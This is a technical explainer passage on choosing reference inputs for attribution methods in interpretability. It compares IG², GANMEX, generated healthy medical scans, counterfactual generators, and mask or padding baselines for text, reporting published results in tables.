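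The explanations were tested on 25 paid online participants, using 155 pairs of species. In the learning phase, participants saw ten pairs of photographs with everything blurred except the swapped regions. For randomly chosen photographs, test accuracy was 80.5% with part matching and 76.7% with Goyal and colleagues' method. For photographs chosen because part matching made the biggest difference, the figures were 82.1% and 64.3%. The second comparison exaggerates the typical benefit by design, but it is good evidence that mismatched parts confuse people.

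Neither method divides the difference in predictions among the features, so neither produces pairwise attributions. To get them, one could compute Shapley values for the cells that the search matches. Using several distractors would complicate this, because the hybrid would combine more than two inputs and there would be no single $f(r)$ to subtract.

Each cell can also depend on a larger area of the image than it appears to cover. In one of the classifiers, that area is up to 212 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, so a highlighted beak may partly reflect the rest of the bird and its surroundings.

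### IG²: moving the image towards the reference

Integrated gradients has the same correspondence problem, because it blends the two images pixel by pixel. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) avoids direct pixel comparison by using the reference only as a target in the model's embedding.

The method starts with the image being explained, $x$, and a real reference image $r$ of another class. It measures the distance between their embeddings in the penultimate layer, $\lVert h(x) - h(r) \rVert$, and calculates how each pixel of $x$ should change to reduce that distance. It changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats the process hundreds of times. The final image still resembles $x$, but its embedding is almost the same as that of $r$.

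The images along the way form the path for the attribution. At each point, IG² multiplies two gradients, one for the prediction and one for the distance to the reference, and adds up the products:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{\partial f(\gamma_j)}{\partial x_i} \times \frac{\partial \lVert h(\gamma_j) - h(r) \rVert}{\partial x_i} \times \frac{\eta}{W_j}$$

Here $\gamma_j$ is an image on the path, $k$ is the number of steps, $\eta$ is the step size and $W_j$ scales the second gradient to a standard length. A pixel gets a large attribution if it affects the prediction and has to change for the image to become like the reference. If either gradient is close to zero all along the path, the attribution is small.

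One example is a model with two features, $a$ and $b$, whose embedding and prediction are both $2a + b$. The explained input is (1, 1), with a prediction of 3, and the reference is (0, 1), with a prediction of 1. Each step lowers $a$ by twice as much as $b$, because $a$ has twice the effect on the embedding. The path ends at (0.2, 0.6), where the prediction is 1. The attributions are 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for $a$ and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for $b$.

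A direct comparison with the reference would give 2 to $a$ and 0 to $b$, since $b$ is a matched feature. IG² therefore breaks the rule that matched features get no attribution. It uses the reference to guide the comparison, but its attributions add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the prediction for the final, artificial image, a prediction that may differ from $f(r)$.

With IG², the reference doesn't have to line up with the explained image. Zhuo and Ge tested this by explaining handwritten 1s in different positions, with 7s as references. The most important area is to the upper left of the 1, where an extra stroke would make it a 7. The area IG² highlighted moved with the digit, but the area highlighted by straight-line integrated gradients with the same references didn't. For a handwritten 5, adding ink in the areas that IG² highlighted changed the model's prediction to the reference's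 digit.

Zhuo and Ge also compared methods on larger tasks by checking attributions against outlines of the relevant object or region. The score (AUC) is the chance that a random pixel inside the outline has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second column of results is for integrated gradients averaged over several real references, drawn the same way as for IG².

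| Images | Black image, straight line | Real references, straight line | IG² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.536 | 0.666 | 0.805 |
| Maps of faults on silicon wafers | 0.732 | 0.850 | 0.849 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.705 | 0.698 | 0.795 |

Replacing the black image with real references of another class helped considerably on two of the three tasks, even without alignment. IG² improved results much further for photographs and faces but not for wafers, which all have the same round shape and position and may need little alignment. On the ImageNet deletion test, where lower is better, the two methods with real references scored 0.115 and 0.116, compared with 0.205 for the black image.

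The outline score is valid only if the model uses the object itself. A faithful explanation of the gull classifier would highlight the water and get a low score. IG² is also slow. With about ten references per image, it took 108 seconds to explain an ImageNet photograph, compared with 8 seconds for ordinary integrated gradients.

### Which reference works best for IG²?

Zhuo and Ge report that the reference's class affects the attributions much more than which image is chosen from that class. This agrees with Goyal and colleagues' finding for birds. Zhuo and Ge therefore average over references from many classes by default, with one or two images from each.

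One experiment tested the effect of similarity on 300 face images from CelebA, a collection in which each face has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "smiling" or "wearing earrings". Explanations of why the model detected earrings used references with and without earrings, and similarity was measured by how many labels differed from those of the explained face. References without earrings but with otherwise similar labels gave the best attributions, which were concentrated on the earrings. The scores fell as more labels differed, and references with earrings gave the worst results.

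This is some of the most direct evidence for choosing a reference that is similar but has a different outcome. However, it depends on having a collection with detailed labels, and it doesn't show whether closeness in an embedding would work as well as closeness in labels.

The results on ImageNet were more mixed. Zhuo and Ge compared references from related classes (those among the model's top few predictions for the image) with references from other classes chosen at random. They separated photographs containing other objects, such as a saxophone with its player, from those showing the subject on a plain background.

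| Photographs | AUC, related classes | AUC, random classes |
|---|---|---|
| With other objects | 0.905 | 0.864 |
| Plain background | 0.755 | 0.781 |
| All | 0.798 | 0.805 |

References from related classes worked better than those from random classes when the photograph contained other objects to ignore, probably because related references often contain the same kinds of object. If both images show a musician, for example, the musician does little to distinguish them, and the attribution stays on the instrument. Related classes did slightly worse on photographs with plain backgrounds. These made up about 72% of the photographs, so random classes did marginally better overall.

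The lower score on plain backgrounds may be due more to the measure than to the references. A Doberman and another breed of dog have most of their body in common, so comparing them should highlight only the parts that differ. The outline covers the whole dog, so the score penalises an explanation that leaves out the legs and back. But leaving them out could be correct when the question is "Why a Doberman and not a Rottweiler?" On the deletion test, which doesn't use outlines, related classes did slightly better for both kinds of photograph.

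IG² can also explain text classifiers. One classifier labelled a question about the name of a Protestant revolt as asking for an "entity". IG² highlighted the word "revolt" with almost all references from other classes, but the sign of the word's attribution reversed with references from the same class.

### Opposite-class references for pathology slides

No reference can line up with the explained image when the images are microscope slides of tissue, because a patch of one patient's tissue has no counterpart in another's. A slide is so large that software divides it into many patches and represents each by an embedding. A classifier then combines the embeddings to decide whether the slide contains a tumour.

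Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, considered several references for this task and rejected most of them. A vector of zeros may be off-distribution or have an unintended meaning in the embedding. The dataset average leans towards the most common class. Randomly chosen patches may come from slides of the same class, which weakens the contrast. They therefore take random patches from 30 slides of the opposite class, so the reference for a tumour slide is a mixture of healthy tissue from many slides. This meets the requirement for a different outcome, but the method does not look for similar tissue.

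They also changed the formula. Their method follows the same straight line as integrated gradients, but instead of the prediction itself it uses the squared distance between the model's class scores and those for the reference:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - r_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \lVert f(\gamma(\alpha)) - f(r) \rVert^2}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $f$ gives the scores for all classes and $\gamma(\alpha)$ is a point on the line. The attributions add up to $\lVert f(x) - f(r) \rVert^2$. This total is never negative, so it shows how far apart the two predictions are but not which class's score increased.

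Vu and colleagues evaluated the method with a form of insertion test. They started with patches from the opposite class, added the slide's own patches from highest to lowest attribution, and recorded how soon the classifier gave the correct label. On breast-cancer slides, the new formula scored 0.950 with one classifier and 0.965 with the other, compared with 0.891 and 0.962 for ordinary integrated gradients.

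All the methods that needed a reference used the same references, so these results compare formulas and don't test the choice of reference. The only hint about whether a reference helps comes from the plain gradient, which uses none and scored 0.893 and 0.961. Ordinary integrated gradients with opposite-class references did no better on these slides.

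## Can a reference image be generated when none is close?

Like tissue slides, many ordinary photographs have no close match in the available collection. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) measured this problem in *GANMEX* on three collections of small images. For each image, they compared the nearest training image from a chosen other class with a reference that a neural network had generated for that image. The table gives the average pixel distance from the explained image to each type of reference.

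| Collection | Nearest training image | Generated image | Random image of the class | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 7.18 | 7.17 | 10.32 | 9.28 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 5.94 | 3.42 | 15.44 | 26.52 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 10.54 | 6.89 | 19.01 | 29.04 |

For handwritten digits, which all have the same plain background, searching for a real reference image worked as well as generating one. House numbers vary in font, colour and surroundings, and for them the generated reference was 42% closer to the input than the nearest real image. Much of the extra distance to a real image comes from differences unrelated to the class, but these still affect the explanation. With the nearest real house number as the reference, more of the attribution fell on the background. In comparisons of apples with oranges, the attribution maps sometimes showed things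 that were only in the reference.

Shih and colleagues did not try searching with an embedding such as DreamSim, which might have found references that people would judge more similar. Such a search probably wouldn't have solved this problem, though, because two photographs can look alike while differing in almost every pixel.

### The GANMEX objective

GANMEX looks for an image $r$ of the target class $c$ that minimises

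$$\lVert x - r \rVert \;-\; \log R(r) \;-\; \log S_c(r)$$

The distance $\lVert x - r \rVert$ keeps the reference close to the explained image $x$. $R(r)$ is the probability that $r$ is a realistic image, and $S_c(r)$ is the probability the explained model gives $r$ of being in class $c$. The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so an image gets a heavy penalty if it is unrealistic or if the model assigns it to another class. The invented numbers below show how the terms combine when the explained image is a 0 and the target class is 6.

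| Candidate reference | Distance | $R$ | $S_6$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 0, unchanged | 0 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 9.22 |
| The 0 with tiny changes that fool the model | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 7.42 |
| Nearest 6 in the training set | 6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 6.02 |
| The 0 redrawn as a 6 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 3.27 |

Without the class term, the best reference would be the explained image itself. Without the realism term, it would be an altered copy of that image that the model misclassifies as a 6. Without the distance term, any typical 6 would do.

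Searching through all possible images is impractical, so Shih and colleagues trained a network to produce the reference in one step. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. They started from StarGAN, whose generator turns an image of one class into an image of another. StarGAN also has a class discriminator, which judges whether the result belongs to the intended class. GANMEX replaces this class discriminator with the explained model, whose weights stay fixed. If $r = G(x, c)$ is the generator's output, the generator learns to minimise

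$$\lambda_{1} \log\bigl(1 - D(r)\bigr) - \lambda_{2} \log S_c(r) + \lambda_{3} \lVert x - G(r, c_x) \rVert_1 + \lambda_{4} \lVert x - r \rVert_1$$

Here $D(r)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $r$ is real, $c_x$ is the original class, and the $\lambda$s weight the terms. The terms for realism, class and distance match those in the objective above. The term with $\lambda_3$ comes from StarGAN and requires that translating the reference back recovers the original image.

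The translate-back term alone doesn't keep the reference close. Shih and colleagues showed this by colouring handwritten digits red, green or blue at random, so that colour was unrelated to class. A good reference for a red 0 is a red 6, because a difference in colour would add irrelevant pixels to the comparison. Without the distance term, the generator often changed the colour. If it turns every red digit green and every green digit red, translating back still recovers the original perfectly. With the distance term, the colour stayed the same with or without the translate-back term. The translate-back term mainly helped training converge.

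### Why the explained model has to guide the generator

A separate class discriminator would learn what sixes look like from the data, so the generator would produce much the same reference for every digit classifier, even one that had learned something odd. If the explained model replaces the discriminator, the generator has to make the changes that lead that particular model to classify the image as a six.

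Shih and colleagues tested this by randomising the weights of a digit classifier layer by layer, starting from the output. This gradually erased everything the model had learned, so a faithful explanation should have degraded too. With a black reference, the maps from integrated gradients and two other methods still showed the shape of the digit. With GANMEX, both the references and the maps changed. A GAN with its own class discriminator made references similar to GANMEX's for the intact classifier, but its references and maps barely changed when the weights were randomised.

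This is good evidence against the separate discriminator but weaker evidence for GANMEX, because a generator guided by a random classifier would almost certainly produce different images. The check shows that the explanation depends on the model but not that it is correct.

### The composite-image test

Shih and colleagues built a test with a known answer from photographs of a bedroom or a bamboo forest with a pizza or a stop sign pasted on. They treated each of the four combinations as a class. The attribution should fall on whichever part, object or scene, differs between the explained image and the target class. For example, if both have the bedroom but different objects, it should fall on the object. The score is the average size of the attribution per pixel in the shared area divided by the average in the area that differs, so lower is better. All the results below use integrated gradients.

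| Reference | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.711 | 2.440 | 1.591 |
| Nearest training image | 0.850 | 1.254 | 0.852 |
| Random images of the target class | 0.610 | 1.074 | 0.846 |
| Generated image | 0.459 | 1.027 | 0.747 |

The generated reference did best in every column, and the black image did worst overall. But when only the scene differed, even the generated reference scored slightly above 1, so the shared object got a little more attribution per pixel than the scene.

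One of the three scores reported for the nearest training image is probably a misprint. For every other reference, the overall score is within 0.02 of the average of the two partial scores, but for the nearest training image the overall score is 0.852 and the average is 1.052. As reported, the nearest training image did worse than black when only the object differed, which would be a striking failure for retrieval. If the overall score is wrong, retrieval did even worse than reported. If the object score is wrong and should be 0.450, the nearest image did about as well as the generated one when only the object differed.

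Other results also suggest that generating a reference image works modestly better than retrieving one. In house-number photographs, the margins rarely contain the main digit, so they should get little attribution. The ratio of attribution in the margins to attribution in the centre was 0.268 with a black reference image, 0.128 with the nearest training image and 0.113 with a generated image. However, on tests that change one pixel at a time, random images of the target class generally did better than both the nearest training image and the generated image under integrated gradients.

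A GANMEX reference can help with debugging. For a ship misclassified as an aeroplane, the generator can produce a ship that is more typical by the classifier's standards. Attributions made with this reference highlighted the pointed front and the missing sea horizon. Training the generator took between 5 and 24 hours, depending on the dataset, and each reference then took less than a tenth of a second. However, each new classifier needs a new generator, and Shih and colleagues found that quality depends on image size, the number of classes and the number of examples per class.

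### Healthy versions of medical images

Generated references are useful in medicine because they can show what a scan might look like if the patient were healthy. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) point out that a black reference can be misleading here, because some diseases appear as an absence. For example, manometry records the pressure in the oesophagus during swallowing, and a weak swallow appears as low values. These values nearly match a black reference, so integrated gradients gives almost no attribution to the area that shows the disease. A collapsed lung causes a similar problem, because it can leave a dark region on a chest X-ray.

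They generated healthy versions in two ways. The first used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short vector, its latent code, and rebuilds the image from it. They adjusted the diseased image's code until the classifier was 99% confident that the rebuilt image was healthy. The second method used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. They added noise to the scan and let the model remove it while steering towards the label "healthy". Only the VAE method used the classifier being explained, so any benefit from the diffusion images can't come from using the same classifier to make the reference and compute the attributions.

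The test images were 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans, each with an outline of the diseased area. The table shows the share of the attribution that fell outside the outline. Every row except the last uses integrated gradients.

| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
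| One random healthy image | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 50 random healthy images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Diffusion image | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| VAE image | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| VAE image, plain pixel difference | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The generated references gave the best results on manometry and brain scans and at least matched the alternatives on most measures for chest X-rays. The improvement was modest, since most of the attribution still fell outside the outline. Averaging over 50 generated references instead of one made almost no difference. IG², which synthesises its own endpoint, did worse than a black image on all three collections.

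Geiger and colleagues compared their references with random healthy images and with the average healthy image, but not with the nearest healthy image. Their study therefore shows that a reference should fit the individual patient, but not whether it must be generated.

They also give a theoretical reason for wanting a close fit. Let $r^*$ be the perfect healthy version of $x$, identical to it everywhere except in the diseased area. Every other pixel is then a matched feature and gets no attribution. For an imperfect reference $r$, they prove that

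$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x; r) - \mathrm{IG}(x; r^*) \rVert \;\le\; \Bigl(\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert x - r^* \rVert + G\Bigr)\,\lVert r - r^* \rVert$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the model's gradient can change and $G$ is the largest gradient for any pixel along the way. The part with $L$ covers the error from following a different path, and the part with $G$ covers the error from starting at the wrong pixel values. The right-hand side shrinks as $r$ approaches $r^*$. But it is only an upper limit, so a closer reference can still give a worse explanation in a particular case.

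Nobody knows $r^*$ for a real patient, so Geiger and colleagues added tumour-shaped objects to healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect them. The untouched scans were then the perfect references. As they moved the reference from the untouched scan through the generated versions to a black image, the attributions gradually got worse, as the theory suggests.

### Describing the change in words

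Even with a perfect reference, a map of important pixels may not make clear what changed. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) describes the change with named properties such as "wears lipstick".

Their method finds the latent code $z$ of the explained image and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the model's output most:

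$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z f\bigl(G(z)\bigr)$$

Here $G$ turns a code into an image and $\eta$ is the step size. To lower the output, the method steps in the opposite direction. It stops when the output reaches a chosen target, and the image at that point is the reference. The method has no separate penalty for distance, but the reference tends to stay close to the explained image because the search starts there and stops as soon as it reaches the target. In one example, a classifier had misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the path towards the correct class gradually lengthened the stroke at the top left.

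To describe the change, Goldwasser and Hooker train a small model $g_a$ to detect each named property $a$ and compare its output for the two images:

$$\phi_a = \frac{g_a(r) - g_a(x)}{\text{range of } a}$$

They tried this on CelebA faces with classifiers for age, gender and attractiveness. For example, when the reference made a woman look older, the scores highlighted whiter hair and less make-up.

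Named properties avoid the correspondence problem, because "wears lipstick" means the same in every photograph, like a column in a table. But the scores measure how much each property changed, not how much the change affected the output of the explained model $f$. If the generator removes lipstick whenever it whitens hair, both properties get a score, even if $f$ ignores lipstick. The scores are not pairwise attributions, because their formula doesn't contain $f$ and they don't add up to $f(r) - f(x)$.

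The list of properties can also be incomplete. One reference for the gender classifier had visibly shorter hair, but CelebA has no label for hair length, so the scores did not reflect the change. The generator also changed the profile, eyes or hair of some faces before the search began. Goldwasser and Hooker present examples rather than a comparison with other methods, because they aimed for a method that is easy to implement.

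### Differences that the generator adds or hides

A generator's training images can bias the reference it produces. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018) showed this in networks that translate one type of brain scan into another. The network removed tumours from the scans when the target collection contained none, and added them when every scan in the collection had tumours. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, describes one such network that learned to hide features of the original scan in its output. The review suggests an extra penalty for altering areas that experts have marked.

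To make a healthy reference, the generator should remove the tumour, but it could also change anything else that differs between the collections. If the healthy scans came mostly from younger people, it might make the brain look younger too. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that it is hard to tell whether such a change comes from the classifier, the generator or the search. Its method builds the altered image from evidence extracted from the classifier, without training a generator.

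The attribution step can discount irrelevant differences that the generator adds, because it runs the model again and can give little weight to changes that barely affect the output. In an example from Sobieski and Biecek (2024), *Global Counterfactual Directions*, the generator removed a smile but also altered a hair clip, the eyes and the nose. The attributions emphasised the teeth and the tip of the nose and gave almost nothing to the other changes. The last row of the medical table supports this on a larger scale. Subtracting the VAE image from the scan put 87% to 97% of the weight outside the diseased area, compared with 61% to 88% when integrated gradients used the same image as its reference.

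This reply doesn't work for hidden differences. Suppose a model adds 0.6 to its tumour score for a visible tumour and 0.3 for a mark left by one hospital's scanner, and reports a tumour when the score is above 0.5. A scan with both scores 0.9. If the generator removes only the tumour, the score falls to 0.3 and the reference counts as healthy. The mark is in both images, so it gets no attribution, and the explanation doesn't show that the model uses it. Comparing the scan with a real healthy one without the mark would have revealed this. Measuring the attribution's overlap with an outline of the tumour can't detect the failure, and gives a better result when the mark is left out.

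If the weights were the other way round, removing the tumour would leave a score of 0.6, still above the threshold, so a generator guided by the model would have to change the mark as well. This is the main argument for GANMEX's design. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) instead leaves out the classifier, because a generator guided by a classifier picks up its shortcuts. The method compares a collection of healthy people with a collection of patients, separates what the two have in common from what is specific to each, and swaps only the specific part. Leaving out the classifier makes sense for studying a disease, but a developer who wants to explain a model is often looking for those shortcuts.

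Generating several references that each change one thing can help reveal hidden differences. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) split an image embedding into thousands of directions and move along one at a time, staying within the range found in real images. They count a change only if the real classifier reverses its decision and a check of the new image confirms the move along the intended direction. This revealed that a classifier distinguishing freight cars from passenger cars relied on railway tracks. Correcting this reliance raised accuracy, averaged over groups with and without the tracks, from 96.4% to 97.2%.

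A developer who suspects that a particular area affects the decision can restrict the changes to that area, as Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024) propose in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*. They argue that changes scattered over the whole image invite people to see what they expected. If the decision reverses when only the chosen region changes, then changing that region is enough to change the outcome, though other regions may matter too.

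### References that merely fool the model

Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to notice that reverse the classifier's decision. A search based only on distance and the model's output will readily find one. An adversarial example makes a bad reference because it looks identical to the original image, so the attribution method has to divide a large difference in predictions among tiny differences between pixels.

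Goldwasser and Hooker search among latent codes, so that every step produces an image that fits the generator's model of natural images. This helps, but Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that it isn't enough, because a classifier can also have local quirks among realistic images. To detect references that exploit these quirks, they trained a second network, with different starting weights, to imitate the classifier. A reference that reverses the classifier's decision but not the copy's probably relies on a quirk. The table shows the percentage of successful references that also worked on the copy. All four methods in the table use a diffusion model to keep images realistic.

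| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | 98.0 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 92.6 |
| Smiling faces with a misleading copyright tag | 55.9 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 100.0 |
| Tumour tissue | 29.2 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 100.0 |

SCE is the paper's own method. It follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier, which has fewer small bumps to exploit, and then checks the result on the original classifier. On a simple task with grey squares, removing the diffusion model lowered SCE's score from 96.1% to 41.4%. Without smoothing, it reversed only 2% of decisions.

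The test may favour SCE, because a reference designed to work on one imitation of the classifier is likely to work on another. Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper that meaningless changes can score well if they transfer between the models. The 2025 paper suggests using generated images as references for attribution, but leaves this to future work.

### Can anyone check an invented reference?

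Vu and colleagues build their references from patches of real slides, so a pathologist can look up every patch. A generated scan doesn't come from a patient, so nobody can check whether the diagnosis was right or what happened next. Geiger and colleagues accept this limitation and present their generated images only as more plausible references than the usual ones.

A reader can still put the two images side by side. This may be easier than comparing two real patients, because the generated scan keeps most of the patient's anatomy. Geiger and colleagues found that the average change per pixel was 1.7 to 5.4 times as large inside the diseased area as outside it. They also measured how far the generated images were from real healthy ones in the classifier's embedding. For brain scans, the distance fell from 1,240 for diseased images to 291 for VAE images, while two sets of real healthy scans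 were 16 apart. For chest X-rays, it fell only from 414 to 388, so the supposedly healthy images were barely closer to real healthy ones than the diseased images were.

These are averages over a whole collection, so they don't guarantee the quality of any single image. A developer could show the nearest real healthy scan next to the generated one so that a doctor can compare the two. If the generated image has a feature that neither the patient's scan nor any similar healthy scan contains, the generator probably introduced it.

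## How is a reference text chosen?

Many attribution methods for text use a null baseline instead of searching for a similar passage. This baseline is a sequence as long as the explained text, with the same empty token or a vector of zeros at every position. Using it avoids choosing a real text and deciding which of its words to compare with which words in the explained text. However, it only works as intended if the model treats the sequence as empty.

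### Zeros, padding and masks

The zero vector that Sundararajan and colleagues used needs no special token, but a network never receives it as a word in training. A padding token fills the unused positions when software processes texts of different lengths together. Sanyal and Ren (2021) used it as their reference in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, although a text made entirely of padding doesn't occur in training either. A mask token replaces some of the words in a text during training, and networks such as BERT learn to predict the hidden words.

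Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for the mask token over the padding token. Training never changes the padding token's vector, so it may be close to some words and far from others. The mask token has replaced many different words in training, so its vector is ideally equally close to all words. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask token, but they suspect the problem with padding is that training does change its vector. They measured a model's output for sequences made entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding tokens, since the reference for integrated gradients should have an output near zero.

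| Length of the sequence | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Output for padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The mask is close to neutral only for texts of about 25 tokens or more, and padding isn't at any length. An output near zero doesn't prove that the model treats the sequence as empty, because a review with equal praise and criticism could produce the same output.

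The choice of reference token makes a large difference to integrated gradients. Sanyal and Ren tested the method on SST2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They removed the 20% of words with the highest attributions and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. With padding as the reference, the probability fell by 0.248 for a small version of BERT. Enguehard followed their set-up closely but used the mask as the reference, and the probability fell by 0.445. Part of this improvement may come from the test, because Enguehard describes it as masking the important words, which makes the altered text resemble the mask reference.

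Sanyal and Ren had blamed the path rather than the reference. Points on the straight line between padding and a word can be far from the vector of any real word, so they designed a path that stays close to real words. With padding as the reference, this raised the score from 0.248 to about 0.31. With the mask as the reference, Enguehard found that the straight line scored higher than their path, 0.445 against 0.384. Their path also made the attributions less exact. Sinha Roy and Kundu found that on sentiment tasks the sum of the attributions was typically off by 30% to 110%, depending on the model and dataset. A more evenly spaced version of the path reduced this error to between 15% and 31%.

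Enguehard also proposed a separate reference for each word: the explained text with that word replaced by a mask. The rest of the sentence stays intact, whereas ordinary integrated gradients changes all the words at once and passes through blends with no clear meaning. On SST2 with BERT, using these references raised the score from 0.345 to 0.392.

Before rescaling, a word's attribution under this method equals the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output with that word masked. Running the model twice gives the same number without any gradients. However, the attributions no longer add up to a single difference, and the method can miss redundant words. For example, if a review contains "superb", "gripping" and "loved", and the model returns 1 when at least one of them is present, masking any one word changes nothing. Each word therefore gets zero, while the Shapley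 value against a review with none of them gives each 1/3.

### What a null baseline leaves open

A comparison with a blank text shows which words led to the prediction, but not why the model preferred it to a particular alternative. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, get this contrast from the classes instead of from a second text. Their example is a biography that mentions "Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery", which a classifier assigns to a dentist. They measure how much a word matters by masking it and comparing only two classes:

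$$\delta = \frac{p_{1}}{p_{1} + p_{2}} - \frac{q_{1}}{q_{1} + q_{2}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the predicted class and the alternative before masking, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are their probabilities afterwards. Suppose the model gives dentist 0.6, surgeon 0.3 and accountant 0.1, and masking "Surgery" changes these to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The same mask then gives the word a score of 0.86 − 0.67 = +0.19 for "why a dentist rather than an accountant?" and 0.67 − 0.86 = −0.19 for "why a dentist rather than a surgeon?"

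### Large language models

Most large language models, including the GPT series, are autoregressive, which means they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. They usually have no mask token. For these models, Enguehard recommends padding, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest either padding or zeros.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that neither is a valid reference, because an autoregressive model never learned to treat either as the absence of a word. Guide Labs, the company behind the paper, built Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that learns to restore masked text and so has a mask token trained to stand for missing words. The share of masked tokens varies randomly from none to all during training, so even a fully masked passage resembles its training inputs. BERT also has a mask token, but its training masks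 only about 15% of the tokens, so the fully masked references in the table above are unusual inputs for it.

Madsen and colleagues compute input attributions using integrated gradients, with the mask as the reference. The model was trained only on the two ends of the path, not on the blends of a mask and a word in between, although they describe the whole path as consisting of states seen in training.

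A real reference prompt contains only ordinary tokens, so it doesn't need a blank. For example, a developer could compare a medical question about a patient who takes a blood thinner with the same question about a patient who takes none. The model's answers may differ in wording and length, so $f$ has to be something measurable for both prompts, such as the log-probability the model gives one fixed answer. The developer still has to find or write the second prompt and decide which of its words correspond to which words in the first.

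### Measures of text similarity

The simplest way to compare two texts is edit distance, the fewest words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. However, it treats "the" and "not" as equally important.

Weighting words by how rare they are partly solves this. In TF-IDF, which stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", each word in a text has the weight

$$\text{number of times it occurs in the text} \times \log\frac{\text{number of texts in the collection}}{\text{number of texts containing the word}}$$

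and the similarity of two texts is the cosine similarity of their lists of weights. This gives the sparse vectors that favour short extracts from the explained document. Suppose that in a collection of 10,000 reviews, "the" and "a" appear in every review, "was" in 8,000, "film" and "not" in 5,000 each, "good" in 2,500 and "poor" in 500. The table compares two candidates with "the film was not good".

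| Candidate reference | Edit distance | TF-IDF similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "the film was good" | 1 | 0.91 |
| "a poor film" | 5 | 0.09 |

Both measures rank the sentence with the opposite meaning far above the one with a similar meaning.

BERTScore, from 2019, compares the embeddings of individual tokens, which depend on the surrounding words. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages these similarities in both directions:

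$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(x_i, r_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{j} \max_{i} \cos(x_i, r_j), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $x_i$ and $r_j$ are the token embeddings of the two texts, and $|x|$ and $|r|$ are the numbers of tokens. The score accounts for the similarity in meaning between "film" and "movie", but a single "not" still has little effect on it. If the four shared words in "the film was not good" and "the film was good" match at 0.95 and the best match for "not" is 0.6, then $R$ is 0.88, $P$ is 0.95 and the score is 0.91.

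Sentence embeddings are more practical for searching large collections, since each text needs only one vector. The explained model's hidden states can serve the same purpose. A good sentiment classifier represents "the film was not good" much like "a poor film" and far from "the film was good", because its task is to separate praise from criticism. But as with images, close neighbours in the last layer also have nearly the same score, which would leave little difference to attribute. Of the measures above, distance between hidden states is probably the best for telling whether two reviews agree and the least likely to find a contrasting review that differs by a single word.

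### Do embeddings notice a "not"?

General-purpose sentence embeddings often place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent (0.96 out of 1). Eight of nine embedding models placed the sentence closer to its negation than to this paraphrase, and in the ninth, the two were equally close.

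Cao then took a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and added a negated version of the first sentence in each pair. The table shows how often the first sentence was closer to its negation than to the second sentence, averaged over the embedding models.

| People's rating of the original pair | Negation closer than the partner |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (different topics) | 99% |
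| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly similar) | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 (nearly equivalent) | 23% |

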